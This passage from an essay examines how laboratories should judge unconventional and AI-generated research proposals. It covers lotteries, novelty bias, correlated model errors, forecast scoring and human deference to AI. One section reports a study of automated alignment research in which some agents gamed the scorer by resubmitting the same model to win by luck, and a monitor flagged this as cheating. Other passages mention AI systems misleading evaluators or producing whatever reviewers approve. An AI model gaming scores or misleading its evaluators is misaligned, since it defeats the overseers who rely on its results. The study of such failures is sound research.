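A lottery can waste money on bad ideas, and we can use the worked budget to calculate how much. If more conventional proposals had been waiting for funding, spending the $180,000 reserve on them would have produced about 2.4 successes, compared with 0.9 from opaque proposals. In the first round, the reserve is therefore a better use of the money only if an opaque success is worth more than about 2.7 times as much as a conventional one. That may be true when a success would open up a new field, but it isn't a safe assumption.

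The reserve also helps the laboratory learn how often opaque proposals succeed, but slowly. If the rate is 4%, there is a 36% chance that the four full tests in one round find nothing that works, so a laboratory that cancelled the reserve after one bad round would often be acting on bad luck. The chance of finding nothing in five rounds is under 1%, so after five such rounds the laboratory would have good reason to cut the reserve's share of the budget. A smaller reserve costs less, but the laboratory takes longer to learn the same thing.

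Critics also say that reviewers usually know something about the proposals, which a lottery ignores. They are right when reviewers do have such knowledge, so equal chances make sense only among proposals that nobody can tell apart. A panel can screen out incoherent or unsafe proposals before the draw, and if its scores have predicted results in the past, it can give higher-scoring proposals more tickets.

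Accountability is a harder problem for a lottery. A public funder owes rejected applicants a reason, and losing a draw sounds like an excuse. The funder can publish the rules in advance, record the draw, and defend the policy, even though it can't defend each result. A panel that separates fortieth from forty-first place by a difference it can't reproduce doesn't give applicants a good reason either. I don't think this fully answers the worry, because a lottery also lets a panel avoid the work of understanding difficult proposals. Requiring reviewers to record why they couldn't judge a proposal before it enters the draw would make that work harder to avoid.

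An AI system can produce a thousand variations on one idea overnight and so account for most of the entries in a lottery. Lotteries for human proposals mostly avoid this problem because a research group can write only so many applications. A lottery that includes AI proposals should therefore limit each source to a fixed number of entries and count near-duplicates as one.

### Ten alignment failures and 1,601 methods

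*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, tested these problems in practice on a large scale in August 2026. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten failures out of small language models: deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in documents), power seeking, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) and concealing uncertainty. An Anthropic study in April had given Claude a related task, using weak models to supervise stronger ones.

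Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed. It combined results from three to five benchmarks and was zero if the model failed to improve on even one benchmark. A method that significantly harmed the model's general abilities was disqualified.

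Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate run, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours working on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap on simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the released model.

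The comparison with people used 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had at least a year's experience in AI safety and could spend up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs, and the human proposals closed an average of 20%. These averages overstate the difference, because they compare the agents' best methods with a typical human one. Anthropic reports that Claude's best method on deception did 20% better than the best human proposal.

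Comparing the agents' best idea with the researchers' best still gives the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure for each failure is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, while the researchers' is the highest of about four. A score near 50% on a single benchmark of 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so if 150 methods were equally good, chance would inflate the top score by about 9 points. The actual inflation was probably smaller, because the scores were averaged over several benchmarks and real methods differ in quality. Results on the unseen benchmarks confirm that the methods work, but they don't correct the margin over the human ideas.

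Some agents exploited the curse on purpose. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of those cases the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by luck. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one flagged method reached the top three for its failure, and it was a lucky re-run of a method that already worked well.

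Before training, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, reasons and data, without any results. The system attached this text unchanged to the result, so the agent couldn't invent a new rationale afterwards. A monitor rejected any method whose code differed materially from its description. Fixing the description in advance makes a result easier to interpret, but choosing the best of 150 can still favor a lucky result, so the winner needs testing on fresh data.

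Additional audits suggest that much of the search near the top of the ranking brought little improvement. On prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7 on a scale where lower is safer. A method near the bottom tenth of the ranking scored 5.6, one near the middle 2.5 and the winner 2.1. On deception, the winner did no better than a method near the middle. Chen and colleagues treat this as an open question because the audits covered only four methods for each of two failures. If the pattern holds, a laboratory would do better to stop such searches earlier and spend the money on testing several good methods properly.

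A narrow first test misled the agents more clearly. When a team optimised for a single prompt-injection benchmark, its winner closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second. On a third, it made the model worse, widening the gap by 11.9%.

### Filtering for novelty

On their own, the agents mostly proposed variations on established methods. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposals used a published technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. When five agents on one team each started from a different human idea, their proposals were more varied at first, but the extra variety was gone within about 20 methods and the results were no better.

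In two further runs, on sycophancy and power seeking, the agents could train a method only if another AI model rated it surprising enough. The winning methods' novelty ratings rose from 39 to 64 and from 42 to 66 out of 100, while the human ideas scored 36 and 41. The new winners matched or beat the winners from the unfiltered runs on the benchmarks. In simulated conversations, the new winner was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy, where it barely improved on the untrained model. With one run of each kind, this is weak evidence about the effect of novelty, but it shows that a filter can move a search away from its usual ideas without lowering benchmark scores. The filter also used little compute, because the agents never trained the rejected ideas.

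### When a search learns to play safe

An AI system can also learn from its results which kinds of ideas to propose, which makes dividing effort part of the system itself. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) automated the step that human researchers did in the earlier Stanford study. Their system turned written ideas into code, ran hundreds of experiments in parallel and returned the scores. They tried two ways of learning from the scores.

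The first was evolutionary search, which prompts a model for variations on ideas that have beaten the baseline and for ideas unlike any so far. Each kind made up half of the ideas at first, and the share of new ones shrank in later rounds. Within ten rounds, the search raised a small model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the best student's result in a Stanford course with the same assignment. On a second task, it cut the time to train a small language model from 35.9 minutes to 19.7 minutes, but the best human solution took 2.1 minutes.

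The second was reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself so that high-scoring ideas become more likely. The average idea improved. On the mathematics task, average accuracy (counting ideas that failed to run as zero) rose from 25.3% to 34.3%, but the best idea in each round did not improve. On the language-model task, the number of ideas that were versions of two simple changes, swapping one standard component for another and averaging saved copies of the model, rose from 51 of the first 128 to 119 of 128 in the last round.

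An idea that failed to run scored zero, and ideas that came from longer reasoning failed more often, probably because they were more complicated. The model learned to reason less and to propose changes that reliably ran. A higher average doesn't help a laboratory that needs one very good idea if the best idea stays the same. Si and colleagues tried rewarding longer reasoning and penalising similar ideas, but saw no clear gain in the early rounds and stopped those runs.

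## When to rely on a proposer one cannot follow

The agents in these searches could test most ideas within an hour, so nobody had to accept a model's claims without checking them. But a laboratory considering a year-long experiment that none of its scientists understand has to decide how much to trust the AI system's recommendation. People face a similar problem whenever they consult a doctor. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether anyone can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

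Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes a novice who must choose between two experts who disagree, without becoming an expert. Most of what the experts say is "esoteric" to the novice, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether it is true. Statements the novice can check are "exoteric". Experts have an advantage in judging each other because they can compare a colleague's claims with what they already know.

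A specialist can use her own expertise to judge a counterintuitive AI proposal, but with an opaque one she is a novice in her own field. A funder facing a disagreement between an AI system and specialists is usually a novice whether the proposal is counterintuitive or opaque. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, signs of interest or bias, and past record. All five exist in some form for AI systems, but most are weaker.

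### What a plausible explanation adds

A novice who can't check an argument's premises can still learn something from how two experts debate it. Goldman suggests that if one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. Quick, smooth answers are a less reliable sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too.

Language models can answer almost any objection smoothly, whether or not the proposal is sound. Carlsmith gives an example in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* of a police investigator who believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and Bob probably couldn't have invented such a story. If Bob were a superintelligence, he could have invented it, and the alibi would be much weaker evidence.

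Suppose a human scientist can give a plausible mechanism for 80% of the ideas that work and 20% of those that don't. Hearing a plausible mechanism from the scientist then has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the probability that an idea works from 2% to 7.5%. If an AI system can write equally plausible mechanisms for 95% of the ideas that work and 90% of those that don't, the ratio is 1.06 and the probability rises only to 2.1%. The raters had much the same problem when they scored random combinations of machine-learning concepts as highly as deliberately composed ideas.

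An explanation can still help by giving reviewers more to test. If the system's explanation is that a compound works by blocking a certain enzyme, a cheap test can show whether it blocks the enzyme, and a version of the compound without the blocking part should have no effect. A reviewer can check these predictions without understanding why the enzyme matters. If the explanation implies nothing that anyone can check, it should barely change the estimate.

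Reviewers can also look for contradictions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and a reviewer can see this without knowing which. The check fails when a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because those answers are consistent. Training a system to answer consistently can therefore make its remaining errors harder to find.

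### Credentials and interests

Benchmark scores are the closest thing an AI system has to a degree. Goldman points out that credentials are a form of agreement, since examiners certify people who have mastered the methods and facts the examiners consider fundamental. Similarly, a high score on a chemistry benchmark shows that a system gives the answers chemists expect. That is a good reason to trust the system on settled chemistry but a weaker reason to trust a proposal that chemists reject.

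Goldman cites a 1999 review of studies of new cancer drugs as evidence that interests can influence experts' conclusions. In that review, 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. AI developers have a similar commercial interest in their systems' proposals. The system itself may also be biased. If its training rewarded approval from reviewers, it may produce whatever reviewers tend to approve, including proposals they approve by mistake. Goldman warns that a bias affecting a whole field is harder for a novice to notice, because the other experts share it. Leading language models learn from much of the same text, so asking a second model may not reveal the first one's bias.

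### Five endorsements that count as one

Suppose a hypothesis has a prior probability of 2%, and five AI models endorse it. Each model is three times as likely to endorse a true hypothesis as a false one. If their judgements are independent, the likelihood ratios multiply to 3⁵ = 243, and the odds rise from 1 to 49 to 243 to 49, a probability of about 83%. If the five endorsements are copies of the same judgement, only one counts, and the odds rise to just 3 to 49, a probability of about 6%.

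Goldman makes the same point with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If X and Y stand for two endorsements of a hypothesis H, their combined likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

A second endorser who blindly follows the first always agrees, so the second fraction is 1. It is also 1 if the second endorser agrees 80% of the time whether or not the first is right. The second endorsement adds support only if it is more likely when the first is right than when it is wrong.

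AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting couldn't identify which one.

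A formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which made their nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli treated the answer chosen by most of 100 people as correct and deliberately included many sentences that people disagreed about, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings.

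At the same correlation, five endorsements are worth about two independent ones. Raising the likelihood ratio for one endorsement to that power gives about 8.5, which moves the 2% prior to about 15%. This is a rough approximation, but the result is much closer to the 6% for copies than to the 83% for independent judges.

Choosing models from different companies does little to reduce the share of false claims that both accept. When Gorbett's team used simple classifiers to read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, pairs from different model families had an average error correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second type of classifier it rose slightly. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, both will accept 4% even if their errors are unrelated, and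 a correlation of ρ adds 16ρ percentage points. Lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 therefore removes only 1.6 points. More accurate models would reduce both the 4% and the amount that correlation adds.

Goldman writes that a second expert's opinion can add something if that expert has separate evidence or examines the first expert's reasons critically enough to catch a mistake. A laboratory can at least ask a second model before showing it the first model's verdict. A better check is one that would fail for different reasons, such as a measurement or the separate mathematical analysis that persuaded Krenn's group about the photon design.

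### Why a track record is the best evidence, and where it fails

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Novices can check past answers even in a subject they don't understand, because some statements that only experts can judge at first can later be checked by anyone. In 2000, hardly anyone could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will be able to tell. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, a novice can infer that she has a reliable method without knowing what it is.

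An AI proposer is well suited to this kind of check because running an experiment turns an esoteric claim into a result that a reviewer can see, and one system can make predictions about hundreds of experiments. The record of those predictions measures how often the system is right, which is what the laboratory needs to know, and good writing can't improve that record.

A system's track record may come from easier tasks, however. A system that correctly predicts 90% of routine reactions may be no better than chance on reactions that nobody has tried. Carlsmith suggests testing how well a system's skill carries over to harder problems. If people can check physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train the system on level 1 and test it on level 2, as evidence about level 3. This assumes that the step from level 2 to level 3 is like the step from level 1 to level 2, and that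 the system isn't deliberately misleading its evaluators. A laboratory can do something similar by keeping a separate record of how proposals that its experts had rejected turned out, and using that record to judge the next proposal they reject.

The winner's curse applies to track records too. If 1,000 systems guess at random on ten yes-or-no questions, about one will get all ten right. Goldman notes that luck is a less likely explanation when a question has many possible answers, such as which of tens of thousands of medicines will help a patient. A system that names the right compound in advance therefore deserves more credit than one that correctly predicts whether a given compound will work.

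The track record may also belong to an earlier version of the AI system. Goldman allows some trust to pass from proven experts to the students they train, because the students probably learned the same methods. That inference is weaker for a new version of an AI system, since the developer may have changed its training data, its tools and what its training rewarded. The new version may be better on average but worse at the task in question. The laboratory could ask it to predict the results of old experiments, but if those results are public, the model may have seen them in training. It is therefore useful to keep some results unpublished for a while to test new models.

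### Registering predictions and scoring them

A laboratory can build a record by having the AI system state a probability for a precisely defined result before each test. It should store that number with the date and the model version, along with the experts' own probability. The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and what happened:

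$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here N is the number of predictions, pᵢ is the stated probability, and oᵢ is 1 if the result occurred and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Suppose a laboratory tests ten proposals and two work:

| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 20% for all ten | 0.160 |
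| System A | 70% for three, including both that work, and 5% for the rest | 0.069 |
| System B | 90% for five, including both that work, and 5% for the rest | 0.246 |

System A's squared errors are 0.09 for each of the two successes, 0.49 for the failure it rated at 70%, and 0.0025 for each of the other seven, for a total of 0.6875. System B also gave high probabilities to both ideas that worked, but it was so overconfident that it scored worse than someone who knew only the base rate. Its forecasts are still useful after a correction. Two of the five ideas it rated at 90% worked, so the laboratory could treat its next "90%" as about 40%. With that change, it would have scored 0.12 on these ten tests. Ten tests are too few to rely on, so the laboratory would need to check the correction on new ones.

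The score rewards honest forecasts. A forecaster who believes the probability is q but states p should expect a score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is lowest when p equals q. But a system can also get a very good score by only predicting that hopeless proposals will fail. The laboratory should therefore choose which predictions to register, and compare the system's score with the score of a base-rate forecast for the same tests.

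The Brier score is a poor measure of forecasts for experiments that are unlikely to succeed. A system that forecasts a 0.1% chance of success when the true chance is 2% worsens its expected score by less than 0.0004, although that error could lead a laboratory to refuse a test it should run. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, is more sensitive. If the experiment succeeds, the penalty is 6.9 for a forecast of 0.1% and 3.9 for a forecast of 2%. Even so, it takes hundreds of tests to tell the two forecasts apart reliably, because successes are rare.

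### Judging a proposal or judging where it came from

Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines the work itself, from process-focused evaluation, which examines what produced it. To judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate, a reader can try to follow its claims or look at the peer review and the reputations of the professors who wrote it. Most judgements combine the two. Reviewers have to rely more on the process when they can tell less from the work itself, so their judgement of an opaque, untested proposal depends almost entirely on the AI system's record and training.

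How well people can evaluate research directly depends, in Carlsmith's view, on the kind of research. It is easiest when there is a clear number to improve, such as a model's error rate. People are also fairly good at evaluating what he calls normal science, because experiments and mathematics expose mistakes. They are much worse at "conceptual research", such as philosophy or forecasts of the distant future, where they can only think and argue, and disagreements can last indefinitely. Carlsmith is therefore more optimistic about automating experimental research on AI alignment (getting AI systems to behave as intended) than its conceptual side. (Undetected errors in that research are a problem of their own.)

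These categories depend on how people can check an idea and have little to do with how strange it is. Einstein's relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because people could test it with observations and mathematics. For triage, when people can check an idea matters too. A drug trial is normal science once the results arrive, but a funder deciding today whether to pay for a five-year trial can only think and argue about it.

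### When a trusted system recommends something absurd

Suppose an AI system with an excellent record recommends an experiment that the reviewer finds absurd. Zagzebski (2017), in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, holds that once we reasonably judge that someone is more likely than we are to be right about a question, we should let that person's answer replace our own reasons for and against it. We can still use those reasons on other questions, but not on this one.

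The main argument for always following such a proposer comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. He argues that someone who gives an authority's view extra weight but sometimes overrules it keeps their own higher error rate in the cases where they overrule it. To do as well as the authority, they have to follow it every time. Zagzebski supports this with experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People choose green about 75% of the time, so they are right only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time.

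Lackey (2018) replies in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* that following the authority except when its answer is highly doubtful could do even better. That depends on how well the reviewer chooses the exceptions. Suppose an AI system is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and the reviewer disagrees with it on 30, of which the system gets 24 right. If she overrules it on ten of the 30 at random, she will be right on only about 74 of the 100. If her ten include all six of the system's mistakes, she will be right on 82. Overruling helps when she is right in more than half of her exceptions, and a laboratory can measure that share by recording the exceptions and running some of the tests anyway.

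Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* gives a better argument for replacement. An expert has normally considered everything a layperson knows about the subject and weighed it more skilfully. A layperson who adds their own reasons to the expert's verdict risks counting the same evidence twice or weighing it badly, so any change they make is probably a mistake. On this view, a layperson should not reject an expert's claim because it seems absurd. For example, a rope around the equator lengthened by 12 metres could sit about 1.9 metres above the ground all the way round, though most people find this hard to believe. A layperson can still reject an expert's claim for reasons outside the subject, such as the fact that most other experts disagree.

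Grundmann's argument applies only if the layperson has no relevant evidence that the expert lacks, the expert's judgement rests on evidence from the subject itself, and that evidence supports only one reasonable answer. AI proposals often don't meet these conditions. A scientist may know about an unpublished failed pilot, and competent people can reasonably disagree about an untested hypothesis. A record on routine proposals also doesn't make a system an authority on strange ones. For most triage, it therefore seems better to follow Lackey and treat the expert as an adviser whose testimony is one piece of evidence among others.

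Whether the reviewer adopts the AI system's estimate or treats its recommendation as evidence affects which tests a laboratory runs. Suppose she gives a proposal a 0.1% chance of success and the system gives it 60%. Adopting the system's estimate puts the probability at 60%, while treating its recommendation as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 puts it at about 2%. If success would be worth 100 times the cost of the test, the break-even probability is 1%, and the test is worth running either way. If success would be worth only 20 times the cost, the break-even probability is 5%, and the test is worth running only if she adopts the system's estimate.

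Lackey adds that experts should be able to answer questions about their judgements. In her example, an oncologist who hasn't seen the test results tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, relying on the word of a competent colleague. She may know that the diagnosis is right, but she can't explain it or respond to a challenge. A laboratory head who backs an AI proposal because of the system's record is in the same position. She should tell the funder that she is relying on the record, and not repeat the system's explanation as if she had checked it.

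## Why reviewers dismiss or defer too much

A reviewer is right to reject an AI proposal if the evidence at the time gives it a 2% chance of working and the break-even probability is 10%, even if another laboratory later makes it work. Dismissal means rejecting a proposal because it is unfamiliar or comes from a machine, without evidence that it will fail. Deference means accepting a proposal because of who or what made it, without judging its content. Trusting a system because its similar proposals have usually worked is not deference, since that record is evidence.

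It is hard to tell from a single decision whether a reviewer dismissed or deferred too much. The clearest test is to keep the evidence the same and change something that shouldn't matter, such as the name on a text. Some of the best-known studies don't fully meet these conditions.

### Lower scores for the most novel proposals

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran a real grant competition for ideas about endocrine disease at an American medical school. Each of 142 medical researchers scored 15 randomly assigned proposals out of 150, without knowing who had written them or how anyone else had scored them. The team measured each proposal's novelty as the share of possible pairs of its standard medical index terms that had never appeared together in the literature.

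The most novel proposals scored badly. A linear fit puts them 2.7 points below the least novel on a ten-point scale, but the relationship was not really linear, because scores rose with novelty at first and the penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth. The 2.7-point estimate comes from the 689 of 2,130 scores for which the team had enough background information on the applicants.

Specialists in a proposal's topic also scored it lower than other evaluators did, perhaps because they noticed more flaws. The gap between evaluators whose work was closest to the proposal and those whose work was most distant was about a point. But the penalty for novelty was about the same at every distance, so replacing specialists with outsiders would raise scores in general without particularly helping the most novel proposals.

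Boudreau's team compared proposals with similar authors and topics, but they could not rule out that the novel proposals really were worse, because novelty is part of an idea's content and nobody can change it without changing anything else.

### Journals that prefer novel papers

Novelty seems to be an advantage at 49 scientific journals. In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) studied 27,323 manuscripts submitted to *Cell*, *Cell Reports* and 47 physics journals, and measured each manuscript's novelty by how unusual the pairings of journals in its reference list were. The average acceptance rate was 32%, and the journals accepted the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. Most of this preference came from editors, while reviewers were close to neutral. Among papers with equally enthusiastic reviews at *Cell*, editors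 favoured the most novel fifth by 18.1 points. Papers did best if they combined a few unusual pairings with many conventional ones.

The data are missing about half of the papers that *Cell* rejected, because the team could not trace them to a published version. If the novel papers that *Cell* rejected were harder to publish elsewhere, they would be missing more often, and *Cell* would look more accepting of novel papers than it was.

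Still, the journals and the medical school could both be judging fairly. Teplitskiy and colleagues describe a model by Gross and Bergstrom in which unbiased reviewers score a surprising idea low as a proposal but welcome it as a finished paper, because the paper has results. An idea with a 5% chance of being true is a poor bet as a proposal, but a positive result can raise that chance close to 50%, and the result is far more interesting than one everyone expected. Low scores alone therefore don't show that reviewers dismiss novel proposals too readily. Someone would have to run the proposals and find that they succeed more often than their scores implied.

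Citations can partly substitute for that test. In *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2017), Wang, Veugelers and Stephan followed 661,643 papers from 2001 for 15 years. They counted a paper as highly novel if it was in the top 1% of its field for citing pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, giving more weight to pairs from distant fields. Highly novel papers had 57% higher odds of being among the most-cited 1%, which would raise a 1% chance to about 1.6%. They also had 15% higher odds of being among the least-cited tenth instead of the middle of the range.

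Over periods of less than three years, highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited. Over the full 15 years, they had 95% higher odds of being among the papers most cited by other fields, but no clear advantage in their own. They also appeared in journals with about 17% lower impact factors (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal). A panel of specialists that judges novel work soon after publication is therefore likely to undervalue it. However, these papers had already passed review, and a highly cited paper can still be wrong.

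### Losing faith in the better forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides clearer evidence of error because the right choice was known. In three of its five studies, participants played admissions officers and predicted how well business students would do. A statistical model's forecasts for the same task had a correlation of 0.53 with the students' results, compared with 0.16 for people's forecasts. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's (usually their own).

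Some participants first watched the model make forecasts and saw how each turned out. They were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it work. Among those who saw both the model and a person make forecasts, 83% saw the model do better, but this group was still among the least likely to bet on it. Participants lost much less confidence in people after watching them make larger errors than the model.

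Reviewers are especially likely to react this way to AI proposers because most good experimental ideas fail. Suppose 12% of a system's proposals work, compared with 8% of those from the laboratory's own scientists. A panel that sees the system fail 88 times in 100 may give up on it unless someone shows them that the scientists fail 92 times in 100. However, Dietvorst's participants were members of the public using a simple formula, so the effect may be larger or smaller for scientists using current AI.

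Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the reverse. In six experiments, lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among people with forecasting expertise. This helps reconcile the two papers, since most of Dietvorst's participants had to choose between betting on the algorithm and betting on themselves, and the reluctant ones had seen the algorithm make mistakes. A senior chemist who has watched a system's last five ideas fail resembles those reluctant participants, while a programme officer reading a proposal in an unfamiliar field is closer to Logg's participants and more likely to defer.

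### When advice replaces "I don't know"

Often nobody can judge an opaque proposal, and the honest answer is "I don't know". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on how AI advice affects whether people give that answer. The 3,132 participants answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose the questions and the AI model so that the model's advice was almost always wrong.

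In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the questions when they had no AI and 3% when they could consult one. In another, access to AI reduced correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence more than doubled. Paying people ten cents for each correct answer and charging them ten cents for each wrong one helped only a little. With that incentive and a reminder before every question, people declined to answer 41% of the questions without AI and 8% with it. The results were similar whether people asked for the advice or it appeared on the screen automatically.

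It is easy to trust a machine on film trivia, since most people assume the answer is written down somewhere. Scientists judging an untested experiment may be more careful. But if they react even partly in the same way, a confident paragraph from an AI system could stop them from saying that they can't predict a result without running the experiment. The laboratory would then lose useful information, because experts who said this were usually right.

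Reviewers may defer even more after long conversations with an AI system. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) describes a loop in which a researcher offers a tentative premise, the AI elaborates on it, and the researcher puts the elaboration into the next prompt as if it were established. Eventually the researcher can't separate what a paper found from what the AI added. Early-career researchers are probably most at risk, since they are still acquiring the knowledge needed to spot a bad answer.

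### Explanations reduce one error and increase the other

Having an AI explain its suggestions can make reviewers more likely to accept them, even when they are wrong. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), participants judged whether tutors had responded correctly to students, with suggestions from an AI. When the AI gave written reasons, participants rejected fewer of its correct suggestions, but also fewer of its incorrect ones. Novices followed the AI more, which made them more accurate overall but also led them to repeat more of its mistakes. Experts using the AI did not outperform both the AI alone and experts alone.

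Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system into error, and novices are more prone to it. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reviews studies in which experts tended to discount good advice and novices to accept bad advice. Experienced radiologists, for example, were more likely to ignore a correct AI suggestion, especially if it contradicted their first diagnosis. On a mixed panel, senior members can therefore trust a proposal too little while junior members trust it too much. A more persuasive explanation would reduce the senior members' error but worsen the junior members'.

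Having a person check an AI's judgement doesn't guarantee a better decision. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came in tasks that involved making a decision, while those that involved creating something showed gains. Combinations did well when the person was better than the AI and badly when the AI was better. The experiments predate current models, but triage is a decision task, and AI now outperforms people more often than it did then.

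### The materials study that MIT disavowed

For about six months, one paper seemed to show that some scientists are much better than others at sorting AI suggestions. In November 2024, a doctoral student at MIT posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which described a large American company that had introduced an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists in random order. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials. The paper also reported that the best scientists nearly doubled their output because they could tell which suggestions were promising, while many others wasted time testing false positives.

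Leading economists praised the paper and newspapers reported it. In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the source, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Its numbers therefore can't be used as evidence for any claim, including the appealing one that top scientists are best at sorting AI suggestions, though that could still be true. The paper didn't name the company, so most readers couldn't check the data and had to rely on a plausible story, a famous university and other people's praise.

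### What remains is mostly indirect

The real evidence about scientists is much weaker than that paper's evidence appeared to be. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) surveyed climate scientists who had written an assessment with an AI assistant. None fully trusted it, 69% trusted it partly and 31% did not trust it at all. When asked whether its draft had anchored them, 31% agreed, 23% disagreed and the rest were neutral. The percentages are consistent with only 13 respondents, and people often don't notice when a first draft has shaped their thinking.

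In the much larger survey by Bao and colleagues, scientists whose own research had involved AI were no more willing than others to pursue AI hypotheses, after adjusting for how they rated the hypotheses. Highly cited scientists rated the hypotheses no lower than others did but were more reluctant to pursue them. This looks like dismissal, but they may have more ideas of their own waiting, and the survey had no comparison group that believed the same hypotheses came from people.

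A randomised trial at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference with 24,661 submissions, was a weak test of whether reviewers defer to AI. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared a policy that banned language models with one that let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their writing. Acceptance rates differed by half a percentage point and average scores by 0.01, but neither policy let reviewers ask a model for its opinion of the paper. Many reviewers also broke the rules. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of those under the ban said they had used a model, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy reported a forbidden use.

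None of these three studies compared scientists' verdicts on AI proposals with the results of carrying out those proposals. The Stanford project on human and AI ideas did, but its first reviewers didn't know which ideas came from AI, so it can show that reviewers misjudged ideas but not that they did so because of the source.

### AI reviewers are not neutral

A laboratory with thousands of proposals may ask AI models to review them, hoping to avoid human prejudice. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, took 150 real submissions to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, and changed only the section where authors state how they used AI. Six AI reviewers then produced 23,652 reviews. All six gave lower average ratings when the statement said that AI had done all the work. Three gave significantly lower ratings when it said that an AI agent had planned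 and run the experiments while the authors reviewed each step. Saying that AI had helped with writing, code or research made no significant difference.

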